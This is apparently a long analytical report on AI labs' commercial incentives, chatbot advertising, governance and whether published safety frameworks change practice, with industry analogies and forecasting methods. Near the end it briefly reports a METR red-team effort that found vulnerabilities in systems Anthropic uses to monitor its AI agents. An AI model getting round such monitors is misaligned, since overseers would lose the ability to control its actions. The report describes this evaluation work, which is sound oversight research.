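An analyst should count each event once, however many articles report it. Reuters, Axios and ThinkAdvisor all reported in March that OpenAI was negotiating with private equity firms. All three articles describe the same talks, so the analyst should apply the likelihoods for long, separate negotiations once. The extra articles only make it more certain that the talks took place. Applying the likelihoods three times, as if the articles were independent evidence, would wrongly raise the probability of common pressure from 0.76 to 0.93.

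Analysts can also double-count causes. The cost of computing power, the plans to sell shares and the need to justify a high valuation largely reflect one pressure, the labs' need for money. Suppose an analyst lists these as three explanations alongside imitation, tacit coordination and agreement, and gives all six equal weight. Common pressure then starts with a probability of one-half, instead of the one-quarter it would have if listed once.

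Another mistake is to treat the explanations as exclusive when more than one can be true. Both labs may have needed money and customers, and OpenAI may also have moved faster because it knew about Anthropic's plan. The categories in the calculation must be exclusive, so the analyst should add one for the combination. Suppose this new category has a prior of 0.30, with 0.20 taken from common pressure and 0.10 from imitation, and the evidence has a likelihood of 0.4 under it. The probability that common pressure played some part is then 0.79, and the probability that imitation did is 0.41. Imitation had a probability of 0.09 in the original table because that figure covered only cases in which imitation was the whole explanation.

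Analysts can also mistake press commentary for evidence of motive. On the day Anthropic announced its venture, the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street giants* (2026) suggested an attack on consultants, while Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) described the labs as racing to win business customers. Either description may be accurate, but a journalist could have written the same words whether OpenAI had copied Anthropic, both had responded to the same pressure, or the two had secretly agreed. Such phrases therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence about the cause. The useful part of a news story is usually a dated fact, such as Axios's report in March that Anthropic's talks had begun several months earlier.

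## Inferring what the companies will be rewarded for next

An analyst who knows why a company made a move still has to work out how the move changed the company's situation. For example, a lab that promises to buy years of computing power because its rivals are growing will still owe the money if they stop growing.

### From one choice to the next

For each shared move, an analyst can ask what must be true of costs and revenue for the move to be profitable, which later choices it makes more expensive, and how easily the company could undo it. The table briefly answers these questions for three moves from 2026.

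| Move | When it pays | What it makes more expensive | How easily a lab could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising to buy computing power years ahead | Demand keeps growing and prices hold up | Delaying a model or turning away customers | With difficulty, unless the contract has an exit clause |
| Selling shares to the public | Investors expect years of growth | A slow quarter | With great difficulty |
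| Selling ads in a chatbot | Many people use the free version | Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations | Easily at first, less so as ad revenue grows |

Contract terms can change these answers. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed in a share filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile. The payments could total $45 billion, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to about $4 billion. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, could also withdraw the computing power with the same notice. The deal may have grown since, and an analyst would need to check whether the exit clause still applies.

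### What the accounts show

Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually good evidence, because US law penalizes companies for misleading investors in such documents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Mowshowitz puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second, which he considers slow by Anthropic's standards.

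The filing also shows that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The second quarter was the only profitable one in the filing, with an operating profit of $974 million.

That profit was 8.4 percent of revenue, so it would have disappeared if Anthropic had charged 8.4 percent less for the same usage, with the same costs. Anthropic warned investors that it might have to lower its prices, as Kahn reports. It also told them that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A customer that switched models would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. The market will therefore reward Anthropic for finding more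 work for its models, including long tasks done with little supervision.

Anthropic has committed far more to its suppliers than its customers have committed to it. It has promised at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, but by Kahn's account it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. If it succeeds, fewer customers will be able to leave after a late release or an accident.

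The sooner Anthropic's cloud commitments fall due, the more heavily they will weigh on the company. In the second quarter, computing and infrastructure cost 48 percent of revenue. If the $475 billion in cloud commitments fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would need revenue of about $99 billion a year, one and a half times its third-quarter pace, to keep the same proportion. Over five years, it would need about $198 billion a year, almost three times that pace. Chip leases bring the total commitments to as much as $750 billion, which would raise both revenue figures by more than half. The company told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

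OpenAI's finances are harder to check because it has not yet gone public. If its reported operating loss of $13.5 billion belongs to the same quarter as its $10 billion of revenue, it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic spent 92 cents per dollar of revenue in its profitable quarter. A lab losing money at OpenAI's rate must persuade investors as well as customers, and it has more to lose from bad news just before a funding round.

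### Pressures on every lab and on one

The same event can affect frontier labs differently, even though they all need computing power and lose business when a rival cuts prices. If computing power became much cheaper, every lab would save on new purchases. Anthropic would still owe the payments it had already committed to, unless its contracts let the price fall with the market. A rival with fewer old contracts could use its savings to undercut Anthropic's prices.

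A pressure that affects every lab can help predict what the whole industry will do. If it affects only one lab, it can help predict that lab's behavior, but not its rivals' unless they respond to it. To find out how many labs a pressure affects, an analyst can look for it in each company's accounts and ask what the company could do if it resisted. For example, Google could run its AI business at a loss for years, while OpenAI would need new investors.

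Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing a belief that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research. That belief is harder to classify. If other labs share it, they will all have a reason to use their best models for their own research before selling them. A lab would then gain from having a powerful model months before any customer saw it, and tests that it ran only before a public release would miss that period. But the filing is evidence only about Anthropic, so an analyst would need similar evidence from OpenAI or Google before treating the belief as a pressure on the industry.

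### What public investors add and remove

Selling shares eased Anthropic's need for cash. Based on the figures Anthropic (2026) announced, the company received about $79.4 billion of the $81 billion raised, before fees, and existing stockholders who sold shares received the rest. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

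Public investors have little direct control over Anthropic, because its founders hold most of the ordinary votes. But investors can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion for about 5,300 employees, or roughly $415,000 each. Many of the people who build and test its models therefore stand to lose money when investors are disappointed.

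Investors may also reward some kinds of caution. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes AI agent failures as an operational risk that grows as agents gain autonomy. He expects such failures to cost investors money through legal liability, tighter regulation, security spending, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. An investor who shares this view has reason to pay for tests that prevent accidents customers would notice. But because the same investor also counts slow deployment as a loss, they may object to a long delay over a remote danger.

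Anthropic was already under pressure from private investors to grow. The listing added quarterly results and a share price that changes every day. An analyst could look for the listing's effect by comparing Anthropic's release dates before and after November 2026, though the quality of rival models changed over the same period and might explain any difference.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, while Anthropic promised early that year to keep them out of Claude. Because one of the leading labs chose not to run ads, comparing the two can help show which pressure mattered.

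OpenAI's ad business reached an annualized $1 billion within 200 days of its launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It had more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the business at an annualized $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the safer basis for a forecast because holiday shopping inflates the $3 billion one.

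Google has been slower to put ads in its chatbot than in its search engine. In October it extended ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, to ten more countries, and in the US it began showing them after follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In December, Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build ads into the separate Gemini app (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). The job listing described choosing ads based on the context of several messages. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the work.

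| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | More than 1 billion ChatGPT users a week | More than 1 billion Gemini app users a month | Mainly businesses and developers |
| Main income | Businesses and subscribers | Advertising in its other products | Businesses that pay by usage |
| Ads in late 2026 | In ChatGPT | In AI Mode, with plans for the Gemini app | None |

The figure for the Gemini app comes from Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

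*Claude is a space to think* gave Anthropic's reasons for keeping ads out of Claude. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant can look into the likely causes, but ads would add a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept apart from the answers would reward the company for making conversations longer. Anthropic also argued that advertising tends to spread within a product once revenue targets depend on it. The company left itself room to change course but promised to explain why if it did.

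OpenAI has met part of this objection by keeping the system that chooses ads separate from the one that writes answers. But the ad system still reads the conversation, and a language model suggests ads that might fit it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to keep people talking. A future rule against using private conversations for ads would also now cost OpenAI money.

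### Free users, business customers or values

Three simple rules might explain which labs adopted ads. The first is that labs with a large free audience sell ads. This rule fits OpenAI and Anthropic, and it fits Google if AI Mode and the plans for Gemini count.

The second rule is that labs sell ads unless most of their revenue comes from businesses. It fits Anthropic and Google but not OpenAI, which now gets more than half its revenue from businesses and is still expanding its ads. The size of a lab's free audience therefore predicts whether it sells ads better than its share of business revenue, although OpenAI depended more on consumers when it was planning its ads.

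The third rule, that values decide, is harder to test because both labs appealed to their values. OpenAI said ads help pay for free access to AI. Anthropic also called wider access central to its mission, but said it would expand access without selling users' attention. An analyst who knew only about this shared goal would have expected both labs to make the same choice. Anthropic's specific promise is a much better guide to its conduct, but it can't independently explain the decision because it was the announcement of that decision.

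The sums make Anthropic's refusal to run ads easier to understand. OpenAI earns $3 billion a year from ads and has a billion weekly users, so ads bring in at most about $3 a year per user. According to Rijo, users of Claude's business plan who do not write code bring in an average of just under $75 a month. That is nearly $900 a year, about as much as 300 free users who see ads. If Anthropic had a tenth of OpenAI's audience and earned as much per person from ads, it would make $300 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue at the third quarter's pace, and it might lose the trust of much more valuable customers.

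A need for cash at most partly explains the move into ads. At an annualized $2 billion, ads bring OpenAI $500 million a quarter, under 4 percent of its reported quarterly loss. Google doesn't need the money but is also preparing to put ads in Gemini. The need for cash may explain why OpenAI moved first, since Google could wait. By contrast, a need for outside money did distinguish the labs that formed ventures in May 2026 from Google, which did not form one. Analysts should therefore identify the pressure behind each move instead of labeling a company "commercial" or "cautious" once and for all.

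Three companies are weak evidence for the rule. Even a rule fixed in advance would have matched all three one time in eight if each company had decided by coin toss, and this rule was written after the results were known. A lab that kept refusing ads despite a huge free audience would be strong evidence against the rule. Anthropic would become such a case if Claude's free version grew as popular as ChatGPT and the company still refused ads.

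### Judging by position or by record

People who study the labs disagree about how much weight to give a company's record. Those who judge mainly by its market position point out that a well-intentioned manager can leave, but the company will still be under pressure to earn money. They would worry more about a lab that depends on AI revenue than about one inside a large technology company, which has other sources of income and where the value of employees' shares depends mostly on other businesses.

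*Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's strategy, argues that as Anthropic becomes a stronger competitor for its rivals' customers, those rivals have less reason to join a "race to the top" by copying its safety practices. The essay adds that the labs' similar safety policies may reflect shared regulatory pressure, so they do not prove that the other labs followed Anthropic.

The argument for judging companies by their record is that they sometimes make different choices under similar pressure, and a choice that costs money reveals something about the people who made it. The US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. *Two Anthropics* also recounts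 that in November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the top job at OpenAI or a merger, and he declined both.

An analyst can use both kinds of evidence, starting with a probability based on a company's position and adjusting it for the company's record. Suppose the analyst thinks 70 percent of companies in a certain position would drop a costly safeguard within two years. One of them has already kept such a safeguard even though it lost a large contract by doing so. The analyst judges that a company that will keep the safeguard is three times as likely to have done this as one that will drop it. The odds that this company will drop the safeguard then fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a probability of about 44 percent. The inputs are assumptions, but writing them down shows how much the record changes the forecast.

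The adjustment should depend on how much the refusal cost the company. Anthropic's stand against the Defense Department put government business at risk, so it is better evidence of future behavior than the company's refusal to run ads, which probably cost little. Refusals made years ago should also count for less now that the sums involved have grown. The record must include retreats, such as Anthropic's replacement of its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework.

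Some companies try to change their position by changing who controls them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several such arrangements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. Strategic partners, which would include large suppliers, mostly hold nonvoting shares.

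These rules make it very hard for outside investors to replace the board for delaying a model, but they do not stop customers from leaving or staff from asking for more pay. Mowshowitz concludes that under these rules the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which may weaken their personal interest in a higher share price, but the pledge does not bind the company.

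An analyst should therefore treat the structure as protection for the founders' judgment, whether that judgment is good or bad. Better evidence that it protects safety would be a case in which the trust's directors blocked a profitable decision and the decision stayed blocked.

### Writing and scoring a forecast

"Anthropic will face growing pressure to lock in its customers" is a reasonable inference from its accounts, but no event could clearly prove it wrong. A better forecast includes a quantity, a date and a source, such as "Anthropic's first annual report will show more than $20 billion of contracted future revenue at 31 December 2026." The analyst should also decide in advance how to judge the forecast if the company changes its definition or publishes no figure.

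The analyst next assigns a probability. If contracted revenue grew by 45 percent in each of two quarters, as total revenue did in the third quarter, it would rise from $10.8 billion to $22.7 billion. Discounts for long contracts make such growth more likely, but customers' desire to stay free to switch labs makes it less likely. Suppose the analyst chooses 70 percent.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast's probability was from the result. It is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

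The score, where lower is better, rewards analysts for reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes 70 percent and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90 percent to sound more confident gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50 percent.

Forecasts can also test rival explanations if the explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose one analyst relies on the size of each lab's free audience, and gives an 85 percent chance that Google will show paid ads in the Gemini app by the end of 2027 and a 5 percent chance that Anthropic will show them in Claude. A second analyst relies on the labs' stated values and gives 50 percent and 2 percent. If Google adds ads and Anthropic does not, the first analyst's average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.01 and the second's is about 0.13. Almost all of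 the difference comes from the Google forecast, because both analysts thought Anthropic was unlikely to show ads.

An inference about safety may need a conditional forecast, such as "If Anthropic's revenue falls from one quarter to the next before the end of 2027, it will give outside testers less time with its next flagship model than they had with the previous one." The forecast is scored only if revenue falls. The analyst would then need to know how long the testers had with each model, so it helps to check beforehand that the lab or the testers publish the testing dates.

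A good score on one forecast may be luck, and ten forecasts that all depend on Anthropic's growth may succeed or fail together. An analyst learns more from forecasts that cover several companies and pressures, including some cases where it would probably be wrong to guess that nothing will change. Comparing the forecasts' average score with the score from always guessing no change shows whether studying incentives made the forecasts more accurate.

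## Checking whether shared safety policies change practice

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had one, and the documents were very similar. A framework alone doesn't show how a lab will treat safety, because a company can rewrite the text or cut back its tests without changing the other.

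### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed policies before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies joined later and that twelve had published by December 2025. More than half of those twelve policies appeared in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that six signatories, including France's Mistral and China's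 Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published nothing.

Governments then began to require frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In Europe, companies can show that they meet the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Companies now also have to take into account other state laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315.

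Companies therefore adopted frameworks for different reasons. The first three did so before the Seoul pledge existed, later ones were keeping a public promise, and large developers covered by the California law are legally required to have one.

### What the frameworks share

Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards, and if those are not good enough, it must stop. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve documents.

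| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

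All twelve companies promise some oversight and say they will update their policies, which requires little of them. Fewer promise to stop work or to test a model as hard as they can.

The companies also disagree about which dangers to cover. Their policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

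Thresholds can differ even for the same danger. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the model with having no generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that offers the same help as an older one might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

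### Policies that stay on paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how decoupling, the gap between an organization's formal policy and its practice, can last. An organization can win support with the policy and still work as it did before if it keeps the policy separate from daily decisions and avoids close inspection.

A decoupled lab might publish a testing policy and hire a capable team to run the tests, while its product managers set release dates without waiting for the results. This can happen without anyone lying, since the testers may believe that the managers read their reports, and the managers may believe that the tests rarely find anything. Outsiders would see the policy and the team, but not how the managers chose the release date.

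### The chemical industry's program

The best-known test of such a policy looked at Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after several accidents, especially the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

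*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the program's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, for a total of 22,476 yearly observations. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members, and by 1996, 160 were. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

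King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more dangerous than others and total pounds would be misleading. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 100 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 100/1 + 5,000/5,000, or 101.

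King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of that size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year, would normally emit. If the estimate was 80, the plant emitted 21 more than expected. They standardized these differences, averaged them across each company's plants, weighted by plant size, and measured how each company's average changed from year to year.

Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and dirtier for their branch of the industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the program had done harm. That second method relies heavily on the few companies that joined or left during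 the period, so it is a weak test of whether the program helped or harmed.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A typical member could truthfully have reported large reductions since joining the program, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the program probably did not cause them. Similarly, if a lab tests more than it did before it had a framework, the framework may not be the cause.

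Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully, as King and Lenox acknowledge. But a later study that used a different method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), was even less favorable to the program. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, tried to correct for the kind of company that chose to join, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with similar plants outside the program.

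The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from emissions. If so, labs would be most likely to follow the parts of their frameworks that protect the labs themselves, such as security against theft.

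The program also seems to have protected companies' reputations. An accident at one company can hurt the reputations of others, which gives the industry a reason to act together. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the chemical industry and shrank once the industry had set up the program. Members could therefore benefit from the program's good name even if their emissions fell no faster than nonmembers'.

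### Whether inspection is enough

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the chemical industry responded to the criticism by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline companies that fell short. He thought the changes were helping, but later estimates do not support that view. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants before and after outside certification became compulsory in 2005 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan, but the original codes set no emissions level to check.

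The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Askell and colleagues contrasted with Responsible Care, has a better record. American utilities founded it in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, many of them from other utilities, spends two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks at the site. The institute grades each plant from 1 to 5, and once a year its president reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it there, and a 5 leads to a shutdown.

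The industry's mutual insurer also charges utilities less for plants with top grades and expects its customers to belong to the institute. Insurance alone had not been enough to prevent an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that the operators already had liability cover when Three Mile Island failed.

The federal regulator backs this system with its power to close a plant. From December 1984, the institute's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy them. The regulator eventually ordered a shutdown, the institute condemned the utility's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs. This took until 1988, so even a strong system can be slow.

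The evidence that the institute made plants safer is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care in that it lacks a comparison with non-members. Emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents fell a great deal after the 1980s, but every American nuclear utility was a member. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also criticized some inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

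Both industries had a shared reputation to protect and held meetings where executives could put pressure on one another, so those features cannot explain the difference. The nuclear industry also had expert inspectors, penalties and a regulator that could shut a plant. King and Lenox, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees, add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. There are also few frontier labs, and an accident at one could hurt them all. But they compete hard for the same customers, and a thorough inspection of a lab would uncover secrets valuable to its rivals.

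### Scores for AI companies

Researchers have scored AI companies on different things. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention it, to 100 percent. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the part on governance, and two more checked the results.

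The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, third with 24. Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best provision in any framework on every point would have scored 54 percent, so a lack of known solutions cannot explain all the low scores. Nearly every company scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified.

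The three companies that published before the Seoul summit average 29 percent, and the other nine average 16. The gap resembles the one between early and late adopters in the hospital study, but the early companies are also among the largest, and they have had longer to revise their documents.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who find flaws in its systems. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

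The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero does not show that a company left its models unprotected, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, and some of the sixteen do little model development. A high score may also reflect what a company was already doing before it made the promise.

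The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines documents with evidence of conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of the nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table compares the averages with SaferAI's scores.

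| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework text | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for risk assessment | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | F | D- |
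| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade is the closest measure of what companies do, because it covers tests they have run rather than tests they have promised. Google DeepMind and Meta have almost the same score for the text of their frameworks, but Google DeepMind did much better on risk assessment, a difference that an analyst could not have found by reading the frameworks alone.

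The first two columns of grades and scores are not independent evidence, because the index took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators measure opinion more than practice, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

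### What adoption predicts

Adopting a safety framework predicts fairly well what a company will publish. Such a company will probably describe its next model's abilities in terms of thresholds, report some tests for biological and cyber risks, and revise the framework within a few years. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, even though it had promised in its framework to share such results.

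Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence that a company will delay a profitable model or spend heavily on security, and it becomes weaker as more companies publish one. Suppose half of companies are careful, and that 80 percent of careful companies would publish a framework voluntarily, compared with 40 percent of careless ones. A company that publishes one then has a 67 percent chance of being careful, up from 50 percent. If a law requires every company to publish, the chance stays at 50 percent. Anthropic's decision to publish in 2023 is therefore better evidence about Anthropic than a first framework written to satisfy the California law would be about the company that published it.

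Joining a shared safety program can be a bad sign. In the chemical industry, the companies that polluted more had more to gain from the program's protection. This pattern has not appeared among AI companies so far. Those without safety frameworks have some of the worst grades in the index, though lacking a framework itself lowers a company's grade.

### Observations that would show practice

The strongest evidence that a framework affects decisions is a burdensome step that the framework calls for and the company takes soon after a test. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. These three companies, the first to adopt frameworks, acted as the if-then rule prescribes. However, the evidence comes from the companies themselves,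 and they might have acted the same way without a written policy.

Delaying or restricting a release costs a lab revenue, so it is stronger evidence of changed practice than a new paragraph in a policy. Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, reached the public in June 2026. But a lab may hold back a model because it lacks the computing power to serve it or because the product has faults. To attribute a delay to the framework, an analyst would want to see a test result that preceded the delay and a release that followed once the company had fixed the problem.

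Outside access helps because evaluators can see things that a company would not choose to publish. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An unfavorable finding like this suggests that the access was real. But the test was short and covered only part of one company's systems, so an analyst should check whether Anthropic fixed the flaws and let testers return. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, so an analyst can compare how much each company lets the same evaluator see.

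Incident reports are harder to interpret. A company that reports many incidents may be careless, or it may be looking for problems and admitting them, just as careful reporting could have made Responsible Care's members look dirty. A better measure is the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the company had already disclosed. If journalists and researchers found ten serious incidents at each of two labs, and one lab had already disclosed eight while the other had disclosed one, the first lab would seem much more likely to be following its reporting policy.

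### Holding companies to their word

Defenders of frameworks can accept much of this and reply that even a symbolic policy gives others a standard to hold the company to. Critics could call Grok 4's missing model card a broken promise only because xAI had promised one. Employees who object to a rushed release can quote their employer's rules. A written threshold also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens it.

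The California law strengthens this argument because it requires a developer to follow its own framework. A developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a frontier lab. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The publicity might hurt a developer more than the fine.

A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" where a company would have to take significant action.

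Outsiders also need information that the company does not control. King and Lenox could judge the chemical industry because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began. The White House commitments came with no such requirement, so Wang and colleagues could score only what the companies chose to publish. The researchers recommend that companies making future commitments report within six months on what they did to meet each one, in enough detail for others to verify.

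## Testing whether competition loosens safety commitments

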